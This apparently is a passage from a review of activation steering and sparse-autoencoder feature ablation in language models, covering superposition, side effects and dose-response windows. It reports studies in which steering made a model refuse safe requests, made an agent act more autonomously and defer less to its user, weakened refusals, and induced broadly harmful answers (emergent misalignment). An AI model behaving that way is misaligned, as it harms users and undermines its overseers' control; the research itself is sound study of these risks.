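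*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives the same sum of squared overlaps and uses it to bound how much an intervention's effect on the output can differ from the ideal effect. The proof assumes that outputs are linear in the features before they are converted to probabilities. The bound is only an upper limit, so side effects are possible but not guaranteed when the sum is large.

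They then trained a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a penalty on overlap between its 65,536 features, and adapted the model to work with it. In arithmetic word problems, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another. The right new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, up from 62.2% without the penalty, and the model's arithmetic was about as good as before. The evidence that the rest of the answer changed less is weaker, because similarity to the original answer rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 under the strongest penalty and fell under the two milder ones.

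### When the disturbance changes behavior

Small changes in readouts may not affect behavior, because many neurons in later layers respond only above a threshold. Suppose that a feature affects later layers only once its readout reaches 0.1, and that 100,000 absent features have random directions and readouts that start at zero. Steering with α = 1 would push practically none of them over the threshold, while α = 2 would push about 70 over it and α = 4 about 5,500. In this simplified picture, side effects from overlap are nearly absent at low α and then grow much faster than α.

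The table for three features shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Steering by 1 gives the third feature a readout of −1, which a ReLU in a later layer would set to zero. Steering by −2 instead gives it a readout of 0.5, so the layer would respond to a feature that was not in the input and that the researcher did not add.

Thresholds protect only inactive features. An active feature passes on any change in its readout, as the second feature does when its readout falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparsity limits this effect because only a small fraction of features are active on a given token, and each is likely to overlap only slightly with the steering direction.

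This protection is weakest for related features, whose overlaps can be much larger than 0.016. It also fails when many small changes reach the same neuron with the same sign. Random changes mostly cancel, but an adversary can choose an input that makes them add up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that as superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such inputs, even though the disturbance was at most a tenth as large as an average input. Researchers don't choose steering vectors to be as harmful as possible, so a vector of the same size should usually do less damage. But steering vectors tend to be larger. Kozlowski and Boutyline, for instance, added vectors a third as long as the state.

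### Measuring superposition

In a toy network the directions are known, so measuring how much they overlap is easy. Elhage and colleagues defined the *dimensionality* of a feature as

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²

where w_i is column i of W, ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length one, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each vector in the 120° example scores 2/3. As Bal points out, a feature that the network has all but dropped can also score 1, so the length of its vector needs checking separately.

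In a real language model the directions are unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead use the activity of a sparse autoencoder's features. They calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activity, and from the shares an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

F is 1,000 if 1,000 features are equally active, and much smaller if a few of them dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. A value above 1 means that features must share neurons. In toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the weights.

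This measure is less reliable as an absolute count. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in their text but about 10,000 in a figure. They acknowledge that the numbers depend on the autoencoder, and recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. One such comparison helps separate superposition from polysemanticity. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, is known to make neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons for redundancy. But in small networks it cut the effective number of features by up to half, presumably because the redundant copies left less room for other features.

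Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the *effective interference* between two features as the product of three quantities: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and how strong they are when both are active. Unlike a count of features, this measure shows which ones interfere. In sparse autoencoders trained on activations from Pythia-160M, the overlap among all directions rose during training, but the effective interference fell from its peak, so the features that overlapped most were increasingly ones that were seldom active together. This finding concerns the autoencoders' features, which may differ from the model's own.

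Effective interference describes ordinary text, but steering can create combinations of features that ordinary text rarely contains. For example, two features with a cosine of 0.3 that never occur together have zero effective interference. If a researcher steers along one with α = 5 while the model is processing text that contains the other, the other's readout still moves by 1.5. For pairs that rarely occur together, the plain overlap is therefore probably a safer guide to side effects than the effective interference.

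### The comparison with drugs that bind several proteins

Overlap between directions resembles off-target binding by a drug such as pralsetinib. In both cases, the intervention acts directly on an unintended target, before any effects spread through the network. The unintended effect also depends on dose. A drug that binds a second protein weakly may block it only at high concentrations, much as a steering vector pushes absent features over their thresholds only when it is strong enough.

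The main difference from drugs is that researchers can compute overlap from the vectors, with one dot product per feature, before running the model. Drug developers have to measure a compound's binding to each protein or predict it less reliably from the structures. But the dot products cover only features whose directions have been found, and they measure how far the intervention shifts activations along those directions, not how the model responds to the shift.

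Drug developers also have more room to reduce collateral effects than people who intervene on language models. A new molecule can bind one unintended protein less without having to bind another more, so off-target binding has no fixed minimum. The total overlap between feature directions does have a fixed minimum when a residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions.

Superposition may also make it harder to tell off-target effects from downstream ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections in a model's weights that seem to link two features only because the features share space. They consider these connections a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole rather than its behavior on one example. A researcher who traces a side effect along such a connection could mistake the connection for a real dependence of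 one feature on another, and conclude that a more precise intervention would not help.

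## Whether learned features are clean targets for ablation

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are researchers' main tool for undoing superposition. If an SAE could recover the separate features that a model stores in overlapping directions, a researcher could remove one and change only one thing. This assumes that the feature belongs to the model and not just to one SAE, that it stands for a single concept, that it is active when the concept is present, and that the rest of the model works much as before once the feature is removed. Experiments have found exceptions to each assumption, although some of the problems come from how researchers train SAEs and choose features.

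### How an SAE defines a feature

An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the model's state from the active features:

z_k = ReLU(w_k·(h − b) + β_k)

ĥ = b + Σ z_k d_k

Here h is the state at one layer, z_k is the activation of feature k, w_k is the direction that detects the feature, and d_k is the direction, of length one, that the feature adds. The offsets b and β_k are learned. Training minimizes

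‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_k

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt state, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Researchers call the average number of active features per token L0.

Feature ablation subtracts one feature's contribution from the state:

h′ = h − z_k d_k

*Clamping* sets the feature's activation z_k to a chosen value c, so that h′ = h + (c − z_k)d_k. Ablation is the case c = 0.

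Unlike directional ablation, feature ablation does nothing when the feature's SAE activation is zero. In the earlier example of three directions at 120°, an encoder with the same directions and no offsets gives the absent first feature an activation of max(0, −0.5) = 0, so ablating it leaves the second feature intact. Feature ablation also leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so any part of a concept in that error survives.

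### Features from a second training run

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features because training starts from random numbers. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its counterpart from another training run. The study used the vision encoders (models that turn an image into a set of vectors) DINOv2 and SigLIP rather than language models.

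In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer and sampled 128 features from each. Li then matched every sampled feature with one feature in each of the other four SAEs, choosing the one-to-one pairing that made the decoder directions as similar as possible overall. For each pair, Li ablated the feature and its match separately and measured how each ablation changed the encoder's final output on 500 images. If δ is the change from the feature and δ′ the change from its match, the output error is

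ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. For example, a match that has the same effect at half the size barely passes, because its ε is (1/2)² = 0.25.

| Layer | Features in the SAE | Active per token | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
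| DINOv2 layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. With SAEs trained on random data that had the same covariance as the real activations, one of 2,560 pairs passed in one setting and none in another. The matches therefore reflect real properties of the encoders. But at DINOv2 layer 6, the effect of ablating a feature usually depended on which SAE the feature came from.

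At that layer, 208 of the 512 feature pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both had cosines above 0.7 still failed to produce similar effects, since features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. When a feature had no close match in the second SAE, even a fitted combination of all that SAE's features rarely reproduced the effect of ablating it, so the second SAE had not simply divided the missing features among several of its own.

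Changing the 0.25 bound to 0.1 or 0.5 did not alter the order of the settings. The shares themselves may not carry over to language models. Li's SAEs also learned from only 4,000 images, or about a million tokens, while SAEs for language models often train on hundreds of millions of tokens. More data might make the features more consistent. Li cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which subspaces spanned by several directions recurred across training runs, even though single features did not. If that holds generally, a group of features would be a more stable target than a single feature.

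### Split, absorbed and mixed features

Even a feature that recurs in every SAE may not match one concept. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A feature for cities might become separate features for capitals, ports and ski resorts. Ablating one of them removes only part of the concept, and the larger SAE may have no single feature that covers all of it.

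*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose the word "Paris" should activate two features, one for cities and one for Paris. The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by including the "city" direction in the Paris feature and leaving the city feature inactive on "Paris". Ablating the city feature then leaves the model treating Paris as a city, while ablating the Paris feature also removes the information that Paris is a city. According to Bal, earlier work found absorption in SAEs for large language models, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

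An SAE can also mix features that merely tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that this happens when L0 is too low. In their simplest toy model, five features had perpendicular directions and two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the correct solution even when training started there. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the SAE added some of that feature's direction to its latents for the other four. When the correlation was negative, it subtracted some.

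Training favors mixed directions over correct ones when an SAE's L0, the number of features it activates per input, is too low. In a larger toy model with 11 active features on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAEs to five active features. An SAE with the correct directions had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, which had mixed directions, had an error of 2.73. They proved that the correct solution is not a local minimum when L0 is too low. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many features remained correct.

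The right L0 is unknown for a real model, so they looked for the level below which the SAE's directions suddenly began to overlap more. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this happened at an L0 of about 200. A few SAE features also best predicted labels such as the topic of a text at roughly that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that many common SAEs mix features. The estimate is rough, because the overlap changed little over a wide range of L0 in one of the models.

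Ablating a mixed feature causes an off-target effect that originates in the SAE, so a better SAE could in principle remove it. A better SAE could not remove the overlap among the model's own features.

### Features that never activate

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its decoder directions line up with known concepts. Bal showed that a feature can pass this test and still be useless for ablation, because the encoder determines when the feature is active. He trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on a toy network with 22 well-represented features. He then matched each feature with the closest SAE direction and ablated the match on inputs that contained only that feature.

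In the first run, 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE never activated, so ablating them did nothing, compared with 2 of 22 in the good SAE. In the abstract, Bal describes the 17 (77%) as features that met the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one of them did. In a later, more reproducible run, 3 of the 18 matches that met the standard in the poor SAE were inert, as were 2 of 22 in the good one. These figures are the better estimate of how often a seemingly good match fails.

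The inert matches in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999, ignoring sign. They came from pairs of features that the toy network stored in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and because of its ReLU, that direction activated for only one member. Ablating it could not affect the other member, but steering the opposite way along it strongly raised the other member's output. Ablation and steering tests can therefore give different results for the same feature. This cause may be uncommon in large language models if their features share dimensions diffusely instead of in opposite pairs.

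When features did activate, ablation in the toy network came close to the ideal. The median ablation in the good SAE changed its target about 134 times as much as it changed the average other feature. This precision did not carry over to GPT-2 small, where Bal tried 83 concepts. Only seven had an SAE direction with a cosine of at least 0.5, one of those never activated, and the median ratio was 1.6. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because in GPT-2 Bal had to estimate the concepts from prompts and measure effects on related words. Seven features is also a very small sample.

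A feature can also activate without affecting the behavior in question. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M with a statistical method that limits false discoveries. Only 129 helped predict whether a film review was positive. The test covered one task and involved no ablation, so it doesn't establish that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them. A feature for French text, for example, could fail this test and still be important to the model.

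### Side effects of changing single features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early systematic test, steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The model's general knowledge scores changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range.

Changing features had side effects even within the safe range. Raising a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. This could be because the feature is impure or because the model associates the two opinions, which often appear together in text. Most encouragingly, features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives lowered bias in all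 nine categories tested, although the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found broader damage. It reports that steering Phi-3 Mini toward refusing harmful requests also made it refuse more safe ones. The model's scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell, even though it refused none of the questions on those tests.

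Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. In one case, a feature for evolution and adaptation was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Ablating the feature by setting it to zero changed almost nothing, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. Clamping the feature to about −20, a value it never takes on its own, made the model equally confident in a wrong answer, with little effect on unrelated text.

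Removing more knowledge took more features. Clamping 10 to 50 of them removed about as much as RMU, a method that retrains some of the weights. Clamping did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. To test whether the features' directions mattered, Farrell and colleagues substituted random directions whenever the chosen features were active. This made unlearning much less effective in one model but not in the other. In the second model, the SAE may only have been detecting biology questions, while the size of the push disrupted the answers. Later work on the method includes *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

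A larger comparison of steering methods was also unfavorable to SAEs. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers to unrelated instructions, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. A judge model rated the presence of the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency from 0 to 2. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

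| Method | Mean score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | – |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% |

These scores show that SAE features were poor at steering the model while also preserving the quality of its answers. They don't measure how much other concepts changed, and a low score can mean either that the feature had too little effect or that it damaged the answer too much.

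Testing features one at a time can also miss damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found three features in Qwen3-1.7B associated with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed any one of them, the model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tire. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, it wrote sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. By a strict test, 7 of 72 answers had such placeholders, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the model's state equally far in random directions, so the size of the push does not explain the damage. The features' directions overlapped only slightly. Perhaps the other two features compensate when only one is suppressed.

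### Choosing better features

Defenders of SAEs, including Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) in *SAEs are good for steering – if you select the right features*, argue that many of these experiments used the wrong features. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary, the paper found that features that respond clearly to a concept in the input rarely have an equally clear effect on the output. This fits the last row of the table, where choosing the feature that best detected a concept did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues partly blame the poor results on automatic labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

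Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give an example of a misleading label. The feature labeled as an AI disclaimer was most active when the model stressed that it was only an AI. The model did this in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself, but strengthening the feature enough reduced that share to zero. At a moderate strength, the model sometimes answered like a contemplative philosopher instead.

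Better training might also help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 explains some of the disappointing steering results, because changing a mixed feature pushes the model toward combinations of concepts absent from its training. They did not test this, but steering the same model with SAEs of different L0 would be an easy check. Larger SAEs are another common suggestion, but the evidence for them is weaker. They split features more finely, and in Li's preliminary tests at DINOv2 layer 11, 41% of matched ablations carried over with 6,144 features, compared with 70% with 3,072.

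Side effects are also partly predictable. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. Duan used properties measured before steering, such as how close other features' directions were to a feature's own, to predict which features would have few side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, these features changed about a quarter fewer later features, relative to their effect on the output, than those predicted to have many side effects. The difference was only about 4% in Gemma 2 2B and was not statistically significant in Pythia-70M.

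The best predictor also varied from model to model, so a researcher would have to measure some side effects in each new model before predicting the rest. Duan counted side effects with another SAE, which may mix features together or miss some. But screening features this way makes steering network-aware, even when it targets a single feature.

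## What else changes when one direction is steered

Duan's count of disturbed features gives little idea of what a user would notice. Other researchers have steered models toward one behavior and then tested many other behaviors. They found side effects with every steering method they tested. Most of these effects are a few percentage points, but some are very large, and they generally grow as the steering gets stronger.

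### Nine kinds of safety behavior

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 datasets into a benchmark covering nine aspects of safety. Five are steering targets: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, and two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts). The other four are reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as flattering users or claiming human traits.

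They tested five methods on three models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three methods use a difference of means and two use the main axis of variation in the activations. To measure side effects, they defined an entanglement score:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)²]

Here y_d is the model's score on dataset d before steering, y′_d is its score afterwards, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the target. If steering lowers one of four scores by 20 points and leaves the other three unchanged, the entanglement is √(0.04/4) = 0.1, or 10 points, although the average change is 5 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and removes the sign, so an unplanned improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size.

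Social behaviors and moral and political judgment changed most, whatever the target. Their entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. In the worst of many combinations of model, method and target, social behaviors degraded by 76%, but the averages are a better guide to what a typical intervention does.

When Siu and colleagues steered models against hallucination, meaning contradicting a supplied text, the models' political answers also changed. Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. The largest shifts were 28% to the left and 25% to the right, relative to each model's own starting point. Because the two models moved in opposite directions, the shifts more likely come from the particular vectors, or from how each model represents the concepts, than from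 a political slant inherent in reading a text carefully.

A result in Llama also suggests off-target effects. Two methods each made the model about 50% more accurate on factual questions, but one made it contradict supplied texts less often and the other more often. At least one of these side effects can't be a necessary consequence of better factual accuracy. However, the methods also steered different tokens, so the vectors may not fully explain the difference in side effects.

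Siu and colleagues stress that their analysis describes side effects without explaining them. They suggest superposition as a possible explanation, but confirming it would require identifying the overlapping features behind each side effect. More direct evidence includes the 67-behavior matrix from Ong and colleagues and tests of whether the cosines between directions predict side effects.

### Traits that come as a package

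Prompts can have similar side effects. As described earlier, Cho and colleagues found that asking for concise replies made them seem less expert and less helpful. Length may not be the only reason. Asking for "efficient" replies also shortened them in about four out of five comparisons, but the judge found the efficient reply more helpful than a neutral one 33.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for concise replies. The length figures show how often replies got shorter but not by how much, so concise replies may have seemed less helpful because they lost more text.

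Some of the effects between traits are asymmetric. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient (they won 66.0% of comparisons), while asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (they won 34.6%). Overlap between the two directions can't explain this by itself, because cosine similarity is symmetric. The asymmetry fits better with the idea that brevity itself makes a reply sound less expert, which would make the loss of perceived expertise a downstream effect of brevity.

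Besides adding an expertise vector, Cho and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for both traits. In Llama 3, replies were more concise with the prompt than with the vector (win rate 0.48 vs. 0.37) and seemed slightly more expert (0.71 vs. 0.66), but they were still much less concise than before the repair.

### More effect, more side effects

Prompting also did well in a much larger comparison. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. A judge model rated how clearly each reply expressed a target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. For side effects, the study averaged the losses on eleven other measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics and social bias, after scaling them to a common range.

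Both the concept score and the side effects generally increased with steering strength. On the larger model, a recent method called A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 and worsened the scaled measures by 0.12 on average. A-PSR beats prompting on the AXBENCH score, which covers only the concept, relevance and fluency. But when Yang and colleagues counted all the side effects, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting method without doing more damage. The average weights all eleven measures equally, and the ranking of methods changes from one measure to another, so a developer who cares mainly about mathematics could reasonably choose a different method.

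Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, these gains disappeared or turned into losses, so they probably came from what the direction represents rather than from any small disturbance to the model.

Steering at the same strength can also do more damage on unfamiliar input. On the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by about 0.31 both in English and in four other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A developer who tested the vector only in English would have correctly predicted its main effect in the other languages but underestimated the losses there by more than half.

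### Shapes of the dose-response curve

The target behavior itself doesn't always keep growing as steering gets stronger. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports tests of many personas at strengths from 1 to 20. Most traits became more pronounced at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. The fading is unsurprising, because a model can't express much of a personality without writing coherently. A few traits, mostly related to formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

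Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found three different patterns of change when steering one model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked as an agent on 50 tasks and could search the web, run code and edit files, or ask the user for help. Before steering, it asked for help in 78% of its tool calls.

| Shape | Trait | What happened as the strength rose |
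| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth rise, then collapse | Autonomy | Calls to tools other than asking the user rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per task at strength 2. The effect was similar at 3, and above 5 the model made no tool calls at all. |
| Jump | Eagerness to use tools | At strength 2, the share of tasks without any tool call rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, the model made 4.26 calls per task, up from 1.34 without steering, and most were web searches. |
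| Pure suppression | Persistence, willingness to take risks | The model asked the user less often but did nothing else instead. |

Jumps are plausible in a network whose later layers respond only above a threshold. But Yap mostly tested just three strengths, so an apparent jump might be a gradual rise between 2 and 3. It is safer to conclude that the effects of a weak dose can poorly predict those of a stronger one. Pinto reached a similar conclusion from fitted dose-response curves, which ruled out an effect proportional to the dose.

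Pure suppression may instead occur because a direction predicts a trait without causing it, in which case steering more strongly won't produce the trait. Yap derived the vectors from probes, which are simple models that predict a trait from the activations. The probe for risk-taking was as accurate as the one for tool use (both explained about 79% of the variation), but its vector produced no risk-taking at any strength.

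All five vectors mainly changed how readily the model acted on its own instead of deferring to the user. Steering toward tool use, for example, also made the model more autonomous. In an agent with access to files, this side effect could matter more than the intended change.

### The window between too weak and incoherent

A steering vector is useful only between the strength at which the behavior changes and the strength at which the text falls apart. Liu gives this window a precise form for single neurons. Suppose a researcher adds t times a neuron's output vector v to a state r, and let

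g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

be the size of the push relative to the state. The vector is usually almost perpendicular to the state, so the cosine between the new state and v is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Later layers rescale the state to a fixed length before using it, so only its direction affects them. In Liu's account, the behavior switches when cos θ reaches a trigger value, and the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical when cos θ reaches a ceiling. So a neuron can control the behavior while keeping the text coherent only if the trigger is below the ceiling.

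For simple switches, such as from English to Chinese or from addition to multiplication, the trigger is about 0.3 (g ≈ 0.31). In Qwen and Llama models, the text collapses at a g of roughly 1.4 to 1.7, about five times the value that triggers the switch. In Gemma models, it collapses at about 0.31, so almost no value of g triggers the switch without also destroying the text.

Liu's rule helps explain why experiments at one fixed strength disagree, because the same strength can have a small effect on one neuron and overwhelm another. The rule is much less useful for prediction. For 15 neurons that Liu had held back for testing, it correctly predicted whether a window existed in 11 cases, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 10.

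The size of the push alone doesn't determine the side effects of steering vectors in general either. In Yap's experiments, the strongest push toward tool use was larger relative to the state than the strongest push toward deference (12.8 versus 10.2 on the same scale), but the model still made tool calls in 74% of tasks under the tool-use push and in none under the deference push.

The comparison with a drug's therapeutic window is useful, but the upper limits differ. A drug's window ends where its side effects become unacceptable, usually far below a lethal dose. Liu and Yap's windows end where the model stops producing usable output. Flattery, political bias or poor arithmetic can become unacceptable while the text is still coherent, so a window defined by coherence overstates the range of safe steering strengths.

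Developers often choose one steering strength and apply it to every input. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods this way in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, using one strength per method. A standard difference-of-means method raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on a hallucination test from 0.58 to 0.84, but left the 13-billion-parameter version at 0.58. This method had little effect on the Llama models' general skills, while two methods based on the main axis of variation lowered those skills more consistently. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), developers still choose strengths largely by trial and error.

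### Steering under a limit on lost capability

A more drug-like upper limit would be the largest acceptable side effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used such a limit on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study covered seven behaviors, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards. Raj steered each behavior up and down, which gave 56 cases, and treated each one as follows:

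1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behavior most, without looking at other skills.
2. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest effect that keeps losses within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three protected benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to stay within the limit. If no strength qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
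3. Freeze both choices and test the behavior and the three benchmarks again on new questions.

A setting survived if it still had a clear effect on the behavior and still met the limit on all three benchmarks.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with any steering | Survived both retests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

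These shares leave out cases in which no strength qualified. When all 56 cases are counted, survival was 16%, 71% and 77%, so the strictest limit looks even worse.

Steering reliably changed the target behavior, shifting the probability of the relevant answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points in the first test and 12.4 in the retest. Random directions that disturbed unrelated prompts to the same degree had almost no effect on the target. At the 1-point capability limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on the behavior in the retest, but only 9 met the limit again.

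Part of this failure is probably statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 4% of the results on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. It does no harm on average, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about one point below the measured change. The setting then passes only if the sample shows no loss, which would happen about half the time on one benchmark and about one time in eight on three independent ones. The results at 3 and 5 points are therefore more informative, and about a quarter of the settings still failed there.

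Models that passed the protected benchmarks still got worse at other tasks. With the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test used only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, rose by 6.6% on average, and stronger steering generally did more harm.

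Raj's procedure looks for the strongest effect that the three benchmarks allow, so it does nothing to avoid damage that they don't measure. The benchmarks are also fairly insensitive, because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others, and a disturbance lowers the score only if it changes which answer comes first. A math solution takes several steps, and one mistake can ruin it. If steering adds a 1% chance of error at each of ten steps, almost 10% of the solutions that would have been right will fail. Raj did not test this explanation, but it would also account for the apparent robustness of reasoning in the study by Siu and colleagues. Their reasoning tests were also multiple-choice, and the models had at most 64 tokens to answer, which is too few to work through a problem.

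Even the effect on the target behavior did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free writing. A judge model rated sycophancy in written replies at 1.35 out of 4 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it, which is the intended order. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so a developer who relied on the multiple-choice results to steer against hallucination might have slightly increased it.

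### Broader misalignment

Tests of knowledge and reasoning don't measure whether a model has become more likely to behave harmfully. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that steering can have the same effect. They built a vector from the average difference between a model's activations before and after training on insecure code, and added it to the original model's activations.

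Steering raised the share of Qwen3.5-27B's answers that were both harmful and coherent from 0% to 23% on one set of harmful requests and 35% on another. The model trained on insecure code scored 20% and 29%. The steered model's harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code, so steering reproduced the broad harmful behavior more strongly than the training data's focus on code.

The result depends on how researchers build the vector. Vectors from training on secure code caused no comparable increase. A vector built from training can carry everything that the training changed, and training on insecure code had already made the model broadly harmful. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the risk from an ordinary vector for brevity or politeness. However, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering for harmless purposes can also weaken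 a model's refusals.

In a separate test of Qwen3.5-27B, misalignment rose and then fell as steering strength increased. The share of coherent harmful answers went from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and to zero at 5. At strength 5, the average coherence score had dropped from 94 to 4 out of 100, and only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Strength 5 would therefore look as safe as no steering to a developer who measured only the rate of harmful answers.

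## Whether side effects of steering come from overlap or from propagation

A steering vector can change an unintended behavior in two ways. In *overlap*, the vector already points partly along that behavior's direction where the researcher adds it, so it shifts the readout for that behavior by the steering strength times the cosine between the two directions. In *propagation*, the vector is orthogonal to that direction at first, but later layers use the changed state to compute activations that affect the behavior. Propagation resembles retroactivity, by which a drug disturbs a pathway it doesn't bind.

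The overlap and propagation explanations make different predictions. If steering toward A raises B because their vectors overlap, steering toward B should also raise A, since cosine similarity is symmetric. The two effects can differ in size, because some behaviors respond more readily than others, but they should have the same sign. If overlap is the cause, making the vectors perpendicular should also remove the side effect.

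Neither prediction has to hold under propagation. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the steering vectors for A and B are perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Later layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). If A then depends on the first number and B on the second, steering toward A raises B by 0.5, while steering toward B lowers A by 0.5.

### A matrix of side effects

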